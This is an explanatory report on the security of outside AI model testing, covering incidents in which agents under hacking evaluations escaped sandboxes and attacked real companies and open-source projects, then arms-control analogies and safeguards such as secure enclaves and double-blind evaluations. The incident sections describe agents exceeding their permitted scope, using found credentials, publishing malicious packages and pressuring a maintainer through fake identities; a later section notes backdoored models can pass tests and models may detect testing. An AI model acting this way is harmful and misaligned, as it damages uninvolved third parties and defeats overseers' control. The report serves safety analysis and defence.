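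In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

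The unreleased model stopped once it had concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion but carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 considered early in its reasoning that the target might be real, then dismissed the idea, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

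Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the activity. The third is not known to have noticed it either. The public knows about these break-ins only because a developer reread its own logs, which gives some support to the suspicion that many other incidents go unrecorded.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. According to OpenAI (2026), a model exploited a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test.

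It is less clear whether any of Google's models got out. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but names only Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers whose models got out. Being a customer does not show that Google's models did anything wrong. Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

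Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures by the firm's customers to one issue in a single test scenario. The model's task was to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company, whose name turned out to match a little-known real domain. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. The firm also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours for a testing round of thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to check connections or read logs.

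This account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, which describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The two accounts may be compatible if Irregular is referring to the open connection and treats the scenarios as variations on one test, but the firm does not explain this or give a total number of incidents. Irregular says it ensured the affected parties were notified.

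### The British institute's own case

The British institute AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to see what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

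In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, and it stresses that the agents did not try to break out of the sandbox into AISI's own systems. It also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

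Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left online. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Models from two competing companies therefore used the same leftover material, although neither company had agreed to this.

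AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself in real time. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted area. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the permitted area in some runs where they had everything they needed.

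The tested model broke out of the test environment in about one in 12 runs at AISI, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. These figures differ too much for either to serve as a general rate. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of hacking test, most of which presumably had no internet access, while AISI counted attempts at two hard challenges with internet access.

### Divided responsibility

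In the Irregular tests, Anthropic supplied the model and its instructions, and Irregular supplied the machines. Anthropic therefore made a statement about the environment that only Irregular could ensure was true. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have tested the connection or read the logs more carefully. It is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible, but it does not settle who must check what next time or who would compensate a victim.

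A fault at one tester can also affect every developer that uses that tester. Irregular's open connection affected the models of at least three competitors, much as in the earlier calculation with a shared vendor. Parties that may not talk to each other then have to share news of the fault. Irregular told OpenAI about its case two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the activity, perhaps because it first had to go through all 122 runs.

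Testers often remove a model's safeguards in the tests where containment matters most. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that ratio applied elsewhere, the environment for a model without these protections would have to fail 100 times less often to keep the overall risk the same.

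Such harm depends little on how much access the tester has to the model's internals. None of the published accounts mentions Irregular or AISI receiving weights or activations. A connection to a skilled model with weakened safeguards was enough. The people harmed had no part in the test, so a contract between host and tester would not protect them unless it also covered damage to third parties.

### Whether people could use the same weak points

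No human attacker took part in these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often people attack tests or how often they would succeed. But some of the weaknesses would have helped a human attacker just as much. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same credential for the package server, and staff let a test continue after an alert. An intruder may also be hard to spot during a hacking test, because their commands might look much like the model's. Irregular points out that the logs of these tests are full of attacks by design, so existing monitoring tools flag the legitimate test along with anything else.

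The agents also left material where a person could have found it. During the Hugging Face attack, they stored results from the company's servers, including temporary credentials, in a dataset that was public at the time. On OpenAI's own network, agents running a different model later found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI does not report that any person exploited this material, but someone who found it presumably could have.

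Still, OpenAI had given the agents the ability to run programs inside the test environment, which an outside attacker would first have to gain. A dishonest tester might have this ability from the beginning, as might someone who hides a malicious program in a shared benchmark. An open outgoing connection is also of limited use to an outsider, because it lets programs inside send data out but does not by itself let anyone in. Few criminal groups could match hundreds of agents working for days without a break unless they ran agents of their own, which OpenAI expects them to do.

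None of the accounts reports stolen weights. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data. But OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens for a service where the company stores secrets. The cases are good evidence that a test environment can fail even at a well-funded developer, but much weaker evidence that such a failure would let a human thief steal a leading model.

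### Checks, run records and later notice

Checking the connection before each run would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. It would not have helped AISI, whose testers knew the internet was on, and it would have done little against an undiscovered flaw in OpenAI's package server. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Other proposals therefore deal with what happens after a test has gone wrong.

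A commentary in SC Media recommends that testers keep a dated record of every run, so that if they discover a fault months later, they can tell customers which runs used the faulty environment. The record would list the environment version, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and the model's safeguards. Contracts would require the tester to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test. Customers could also ask the tester to check whether the fault affected their past runs. The record need not reveal anything about other customers.

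Anthropic could search 141,006 runs because it had the transcripts. A smaller customer may receive only a final score, and would then have to rely on the tester to find out whether its model had attacked anyone. The right to have past runs checked would matter most to such customers, who are the least able to insist on it.

The statements that the organisations made in July and August 2026 show uneven progress:

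| Measure | Position in the organisations' statements |
|---|---|
| Check each environment again before a run | Irregular says this is needed but gives no starting date |
| Agree and document the set-up with the customer | Irregular plans a clearer process |
| Justify internet access for each test | AISI has adopted this rule |
| Watch tests as they run | AISI is introducing this; Anthropic is expanding its monitoring |
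| Audit past tests for similar behaviour | Anthropic has done this for its hacking tests; AISI is doing it |
| Notify customers of faults in a shared environment | OpenAI promised clearer notification procedures for outside testing, without details |
| Give customers a right to have past runs checked | No commitment from Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular or AISI |

Irregular also promised a white paper on running hacking tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Woodward objected that Irregular's plans include no dates, no named people responsible for them, and no standard outsiders could use to judge whether the firm had carried them out. The same objection applies, less strongly, to OpenAI's promise to review "in the coming weeks" how it agrees on scope, internet access and stop conditions with outside testers.

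METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Anthropic and AISI have both said they intend to work with METR on reviews of their own cases, and Anthropic's plan includes access to all transcripts. A thorough investigation of a failed test may therefore require deeper access than the test itself did, and the investigators would then hold transcripts that contain working attacks.

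## What arms inspections between rivals show

There is no public record of rival states giving each other privileged access to AI models for testing. The best evidence of what happens when rivals open sensitive systems to each other comes from arms control, where governments have let foreign teams near their nuclear weapons, military bases and laboratories.

### Testing between the United States and China

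American and British institutes test Chinese models without needing the developers' help, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites the British institute's finding that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, perform hacking tasks about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. Tests of published models come too late to affect the decision to release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports no known case of outsiders testing a Chinese system before its release, and mentions legal barriers and reluctance to admit testers from rival countries among the obstacles. Chinese companies have even less access to some American models, since Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models.

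The national institutes' joint exercises have not closed this gap. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the United States held a meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco without inviting China. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that most participants in joint tests are high-income states and that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya designed tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for one exercise without running any model. A rival could in principle contribute in the same way, but it would hand over its questions with little control over how they were used.

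The United States and China have recently started talking again. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and another shortly before their September 2026 summit. Roytburg (2026) calls the later dialogue their first in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit, they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Neither commitment requires anyone to open a model. Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

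Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of the three reports on the outcome mentions an exchange of testing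 methods or access to models.

Joint attempts to break a model's safeguards remain a proposal. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, suggested holding them under academic or multilateral frameworks with strict protection of intellectual property. Organising them could be difficult even if the Chinese and US presidents both supported them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries authority often lies with people who lack expertise in testing models, rather than with those who know most about it.

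### Measuring explosions at a rival's test site

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. An explosion produces stronger or weaker seismic waves depending on the rock around it, so a distant station can misjudge its size.

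The Americans preferred a method that required them to be on site. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave from the explosion crushed the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface measured how quickly the cable shortened, which showed the speed of the shock wave and therefore the power of the explosion. The Soviets trusted seismic measurements more. At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to compare methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. A Soviet team measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and an American team measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

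Each host let a rival's specialists install equipment within metres of a nuclear device. But the host built, placed and fired the device itself, and the visitors were there to measure only the size of the explosion. A cable that close to the device might also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about its design, so later verification rules let the host use equipment to block those signals.

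The experiment helped the governments agree on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Relations between the two countries were improving quickly at the time, so the experiment was not the only cause. It involved about the closest access a rival could have to a nuclear test without seeing inside the bomb, but no weapons secrets are publicly known to have been lost through it.

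The two sides were also testing the measurement method before relying on it to judge compliance. Rivals could do the same with AI by first running a joint test on a model whose weights are already public. They would find out whether their software and scoring rules gave the same results, without putting a secret model at risk.

### Cameras with an agreed resolution

Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, states flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. More than 30 countries took part, including the United States and Russia, and carried out over 1,500 flights. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and radar to a resolution of three metres.

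All participating states could help certify an aircraft and its sensors before it flew any missions. For each flight, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, the observed country could inspect the aircraft to make sure it was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. Its representatives also flew on board. The observed country therefore knew what the visitors could see, and it could obtain copies of the images, as could every other member of the treaty.

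The Open Skies Treaty was in force for nearly two decades before its two most important members left. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. American officials also suspected Russia of using images of American infrastructure to choose military targets. Photographs taken within the treaty's rules could serve that purpose. Russia left in December 2021.

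The same problem would arise with AI. A host might let a tester take home only an agreed set of results, but it couldn't stop the tester's government from using those results to plan an attack on the model's users. Limits on access work only if the recipient can do little harm with the permitted information.

Digital equipment had already made certification harder. In 2018 the United States refused to certify a Russian aircraft with digital sensors, but reversed the decision within weeks. A film camera's resolution depends mainly on its lens, film and altitude, all of which inspectors can check. A digital camera also has software that processes the image, so inspectors must consider what the software might do besides storing pictures.

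### A measurement that gives only yes or no

An information barrier lets an inspector check a claim about a warhead without seeing the measurements behind it. The detailed measurements could reveal the weapon's design, which the host wants to keep secret and which international law forbids it to share with countries that have no nuclear weapons. British and Norwegian specialists began working on the problem together in 2007. The barrier they developed works roughly as follows:

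1. The parties agree on a claim to check, for example that a container holds plutonium of the kind used in weapons. Such plutonium has a low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, so they also agree on a maximum ratio.
2. The host places the closed container in front of a detector. The inspector watches but cannot look inside.
3. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the pattern shows how much of each is present.
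4. Electronics in a sealed box calculate the ratio and compare it with the agreed maximum. Neither party sees the pattern or the ratio.
5. The box shows a green light if the ratio is low enough and a red one if it is not. It must not keep or transmit the underlying data.

Neither party has a good reason to trust a box the other has built. The host may worry that the inspector's box contains a hidden memory chip that stores the measurements for later study, while the inspector may worry that the host's box has a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. Inspecting the box beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem, because the host usually keeps it near the warhead, where the inspector cannot watch it all the time. The host will also hesitate to let the inspector take the box away after the measurement to check for tampering, since it might still contain secrets.

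The British and Norwegian teams tried to reduce this distrust by designing the equipment together and keeping it simple enough for both to understand. Another safeguard is random choice. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and three others to take apart, none of which has been near a warhead. If the host has altered one box, the inspector has a 10% chance of using it. If the host has altered two, the chance that the inspector uses one and takes apart only good ones is 2/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or about 13%. Altering more than two makes the host less likely to succeed, because the inspector becomes more likely to find one. This assumes that the inspector can recognise an altered box when taking it apart.

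The work showed that such a device could function, but it was a weak test of trust between rivals because Britain and Norway are allies and Norway has no nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state, the British played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the weapon material. The United States and Russia had worked on similar barriers with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, but never used them routinely on warheads.

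A yes-or-no answer also protects secrets only if the inspector can't keep asking new questions. Suppose a host agrees to reveal whether a model scored above a certain threshold on a test of hacking skills. If the tester may choose a new threshold after each answer, seven answers would reveal the score to the nearest percentage point, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. The parties would therefore have to fix the thresholds before the test. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, could be a digital version of the sealed box, though each side would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

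### Inspectors accused of spying in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had far broader access than the visitors to Nevada or Semipalatinsk. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go almost anywhere at short notice, install cameras and take samples. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. Iraq accepted this as a defeated country under sanctions, and had no right to inspect anyone in return. From 1996, special procedures applied to sites that Iraq considered sensitive. In February 1998, Iraq and the UN agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites.

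UNSCOM depended on national governments for expertise and equipment. They lent it many of its inspectors, and the United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it. As Iraq became better at hiding material, the inspectors began intercepting Iraqi communications, with help from several intelligence services. The people guarding suspected weapons often belonged to the same security organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that helped inspectors find weapons could also help a foreign government locate him.

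In January 1999 the *Boston Globe*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had benefited from this work. American officials, mostly speaking anonymously, acknowledged that intelligence personnel had worked with the inspection teams and that the United States had supplied eavesdropping equipment, which they said was meant to uncover hidden weapons. In March Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' monitoring system for three years to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. He relied on government employees and documents describing the classified operation.

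The motive and how much the inspectors knew remained in dispute. The State Department denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government, and Richard Butler, who headed the commission, denied that he had allowed it to spy for anyone. Rolf Ekéus, his predecessor, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, including locating Saddam Hussein.

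The inspections had already ended when the newspaper reports appeared. Iraq stopped cooperating in stages during 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, shortly before American and British air strikes. The reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return and gave some support to accusations that Iraq had made for years. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees. They entered Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM had left, and withdrew in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

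Of the arms control cases here, Iraq most strongly supports the fear that testers will exploit their access. It also shows that the choice of testers matters as much as the depth of access. Staff on loan can owe loyalty to two employers, and equipment from a government can serve that government as well as the inspection. A Chinese company would have similar reasons to worry about opening a model to the American testing office, whose staff reportedly had to keep a White House office informally updated. Paying testers through an independent body would help, but the new commission in Iraq still needed intelligence from governments, though its head, Hans Blix, insisted that it receive intelligence without giving any back.

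### Help that is simple enough to explain

A state can sometimes make a rival safer without inspecting anything. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both countries obviously wanted to avoid accidents, and because the early devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive details of their weapons.

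In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared how the United States assisted the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia with weapons safety. He argued that complex safety technology is riskier to share. A state can explain a simple safety device in general terms, but a complex one may depend on the details of the weapon and on skills that people learn by working together. Specialists from both countries then need long and close contact, which gives them more chances to reveal secrets. For this reason, Ding stresses trust built up between scientists over time.

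His argument gives a reason to expect risk to rise with depth, because the help that requires the closest cooperation is also the hardest to separate from secrets. Developers can therefore begin with help that reveals little about their own models. For example, a developer can advise a rival to check a sandbox's internet connection before every test, which the break-ins of 2026 suggest is necessary. Teaching the rival elicitation techniques would require much more detail. Four cases of nuclear assistance can't show exactly where the boundary lies for AI, and politics also influenced each decision.

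The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes judging a technique by how much it improves safety relative to capability. It considers a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable worth sharing even with an adversary. It suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchanges seem too risky. The rule is sensible, but there is no agreed unit for safety, and the ratio may be known only after the rival has tried the technique.

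### Copies, updates and hidden triggers

In Nevada and Kazakhstan, visitors took home measurements, but the host controlled the weapons until they exploded. Information barriers also leave the warhead with the host. An AI tester who can copy a model's weights can take home the equivalent of the weapon. The arms control cases therefore support letting a rival test a model on the host's machines and take away limited results, but not giving the rival a copy, even under a careful agreement about its use.

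Another difficulty is that a model can change while the two sides are still arranging or running a test. The Joint Verification Experiment took about eight months to arrange after the 1987 summit, and designers of information barriers worked for years on equipment for objects that change very slowly. A model that changes every week would go through four versions during a test of 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose. The host could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. An inspector who could compute the fingerprint of the model in use would know whether it was the version tested. But a changed fingerprint wouldn't show whether the developer had corrected a small fault or added a dangerous ability.

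Inspectors can check an aircraft camera by photographing a target of known size. No equally good check exists for an AI model, because a backdoored model can pass every test that lacks its trigger. Choosing a copy at random doesn't help if every copy contains the same backdoor. Unlike plutonium, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. To rule out tampering, a rival would need to examine the model's internals in depth, and the host would have to reveal much more than it does when inspectors measure the size of an explosion.

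For this reason, information barriers probably suit narrow claims about AI better than open-ended testing. They could help confirm that a model is the version tested last month, or that it scored below an agreed threshold on a set of tasks. But a tester looking for unknown dangers can't specify every question beforehand and needs to read the answers to decide what to try next. Parties to nuclear verification usually know which property they want to check, while AI evaluators often don't. A barrier that showed them only whether a model passed could also hide the most important discovery.

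## Technical safeguards and how far they have been tried

An AI test can rarely be reduced to one question that a sealed system could answer, so the host and tester need safeguards that still let the tester explore. Engineers can limit what the tester can access, what each side can see of the other's secrets, and what anyone can alter. Limits on access mostly rely on ordinary computer security, which other industries have used for decades. Hardware that keeps the model secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the host is much newer, and its best-documented trials in AI evaluation have been small.

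### Who has to install the controls

Hurel and colleagues match technical controls to six of their seven risks, and to weaponisation.

| Risk | Technical controls |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarks in the model's outputs; trusted execution environments for access to weights; confidential inference; no-export environments |
| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments for parts of the system; differential privacy for data; interfaces restricted to one defined test |
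| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Fine-tuning inside a sandbox; restricted access to the parts of training that use human feedback |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Access in tiers, according to clearance or the scope of the test |
| Accidental exposure | Trusted execution environments; tools that block data leaks; secure places to handle material |
| Credential compromise | More than one proof of identity at login; hardware keys; least privilege |
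| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically |

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's answers that helps the host recognise them later. It may expose distillation but can't stop it. Differential privacy adds noise to results so they reveal almost nothing about any single record. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, hides data even from the machine's owner. Confidential inference means running a model inside one.

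The taskforce makes the developer responsible for every technical control. The developer and tester share all the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones, such as reviewing session logs. The tester is not solely responsible for any control. This is understandable because the developer owns the servers, but the tester's computers also hold keys and transcripts. Even if the developer requires a hardware key at login, a tester can still expose the transcripts by saving them in an open folder.

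The table has no row for model manipulation, although the taskforce rated it HIGH for write access. Fine-tuning inside a sandbox would help, but none of the listed controls would let a host detect whether somebody had changed its model during a test.

### Limiting what a tester can reach

An interface restricted to one test accepts only requests for one model from approved accounts. If the vendor environment through which the Discord group reached Claude Mythos Preview had worked this way, guessing the model's address would presumably not have given the group access. Each person and each test should also have a separate account, so that the host can close one account without stopping the other tests and can see from its logs who did what. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for the package server, which makes it harder to cut off a single run or trace its actions.

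Hardware keys protect login. The key's signature is tied to the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page doesn't work on the real site. After login, however, the website usually issues a token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in, and anyone who copies the token can use it without the key. Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 theft in which intruders stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. Evaluation software is exposed to the same kind of theft because it runs unattended and can't press a button on a hardware key.

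Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a stolen key. If a tester's key works for 28 days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 14 days on average. Replacing the key every hour cuts that average to 30 minutes. The gain disappears if the thief controls the tester's computer and can collect each new key as it arrives. Automatic expiry is more dependable against forgotten accounts, since it works even when nobody remembers that the test has ended. But it can cut off an honest tester whose work overruns, so the host needs a quick way to extend access.

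Logs help only if somebody reads them and the tester can't edit them. OpenAI's staff received alerts weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old transcripts. UK AISI has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. However, a host that records every request also records the tester's secret questions.

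The cap on outgoing data slows theft of the weights but does little against distillation. At 8 kilobytes per answer, 16,000 answers take up 128 megabytes, about an eighth of the one-gigabyte daily allowance in the earlier example. A host worried about distillation also has to limit the number of requests, which may leave the tester with too few answers for a reliable result.

Charnock and colleagues base their confidence in such safeguards partly on other industries, which already use them when outsiders inspect sensitive systems. Examples include temporary accounts that disable themselves and the separation of duties, which prevents any one person from both approving and granting access. The comparison is reasonable for the risks of stolen passwords and forgotten accounts. It is less reassuring for a test of hacking skills, because the model being tested may look for ways out of the test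 environment, a risk that a financial audit doesn't involve. Charnock and colleagues also warn that AI companies may lack staff with the time and experience to run such controls.

### Testing a sandbox before trusting it

Testers can check in minutes whether a sandbox confines a program to the files, tools and network routes they have chosen. Before a run, they start a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact their own server outside it. If a message arrives, the sandbox has let data out. The program should also try routes that people tend to forget, such as neighbouring sandboxes, the system that looks up website names (which can carry out hidden data), and the cloud provider's internal service that hands out credentials.

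It would have missed the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, because that flaw was in the package server, which the agents were permitted to use. To find such a weakness, someone has to attack the permitted routes, preferably with a model at least as skilled as the one awaiting its test. Testers can also remove the route by copying every package the test needs into the sandbox beforehand. But the agent then can't install a tool that nobody foresaw, so it may look less capable than it is.

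Practice runs without an escape are weak evidence that a test environment is secure. Irregular put its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 simulations. If the true rate were one in 10,000, 100 practice runs would have a 99% chance of passing without an incident. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Trying each escape route directly takes far less effort.

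Decoys can catch some of what these checks miss. A tester can leave a fake password in the sandbox, one that opens nothing but raises an alarm when anyone uses it. OpenAI's agents collected credentials wherever they found them, so a decoy might have given an early warning, although staff would still have had to act on it.

UK AISI changed its testing environment after its own incidents. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* calls this an overhaul. On 1 October 2026, the institute published an update on the changes and the remaining work.

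### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

A contract can forbid a developer from keeping the questions that arrive through its API, but copies may still end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. The tester could avoid such leaks by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights.

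An enclave offers a way around this choice. Trask and colleagues describe a test that works roughly as follows:

1. The host and the tester agree on the test. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same kinds of request, so that both can write their code without seeing the real thing.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the software. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other privilege.
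3. As the software starts, each layer computes a digital fingerprint of the next before handing over control. The processor signs the list of fingerprints with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. It also sends a random number that the report must contain, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
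5. The host sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Both also submit their code, and nothing runs until each has approved the other's.
6. The model answers the questions. The processor encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that exists only while the enclave is running.
7. The enclave sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the key.

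Approving the code in step 5 is difficult because the code may contain secrets too. A developer's code for running its model may reveal how the model works, and a tester's code may reveal how the tester scores answers. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and excludes anything that could send data elsewhere. The other party can't read the hidden code, but it knows that the code can't send data out.

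An enclave protects a program and its data from whoever owns the machine. It doesn't protect the outside world from the program, as a sandbox does, so a model in an enclave can still attack other computers if the approved software leaves it a network connection. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also help with dangerous models, because a model that changed its own weights or its sandbox would no longer match the attestation, and the machine would stop. This seems optimistic because, by their own description, the software takes each fingerprint while loading, so a change made later in memory would go unnoticed unless something kept measuring.

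Secrecy also creates a risk for the host. If the host can't see the questions or answers, it can't tell whether the tester is distilling the model or using a version without safeguards to prepare a real attack. The host could require the approved code to limit the number of questions, or require a classifier inside the enclave to block certain requests, but a classifier would make little sense in a test of what the model can do without one. Enclaves therefore suit a fixed list of questions better than open-ended attempts to get dangerous help from a model.

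### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried this with the British institute and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secrets. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for running large models. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the exchange of code and approvals.

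The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The partners spent most of the rest writing and approving the computation. They found the amount of technical detail burdensome and wanted something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website. The researcher who proposed the test could still see the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for an unreleased model. The pilot showed that two organisations could follow the procedure when neither had anything to lose if it failed.

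In 2026, a developer and outside testers both contributed material that was actually confidential. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its lighter commercial models. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context.

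*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced the trials in August, says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the responses either. Under the terms agreed for AVERI's test, AVERI received the model's full answers, and its own staff judged them. A tester who receives full answers can learn much more than one who receives only a score.

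Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the 2026 trials. The plan to restrict hidden code to approved functions partly failed because removing Google's proprietary functions from the model's software would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code that handled its questions, a limit it knowingly accepted. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and its expected fingerprints, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

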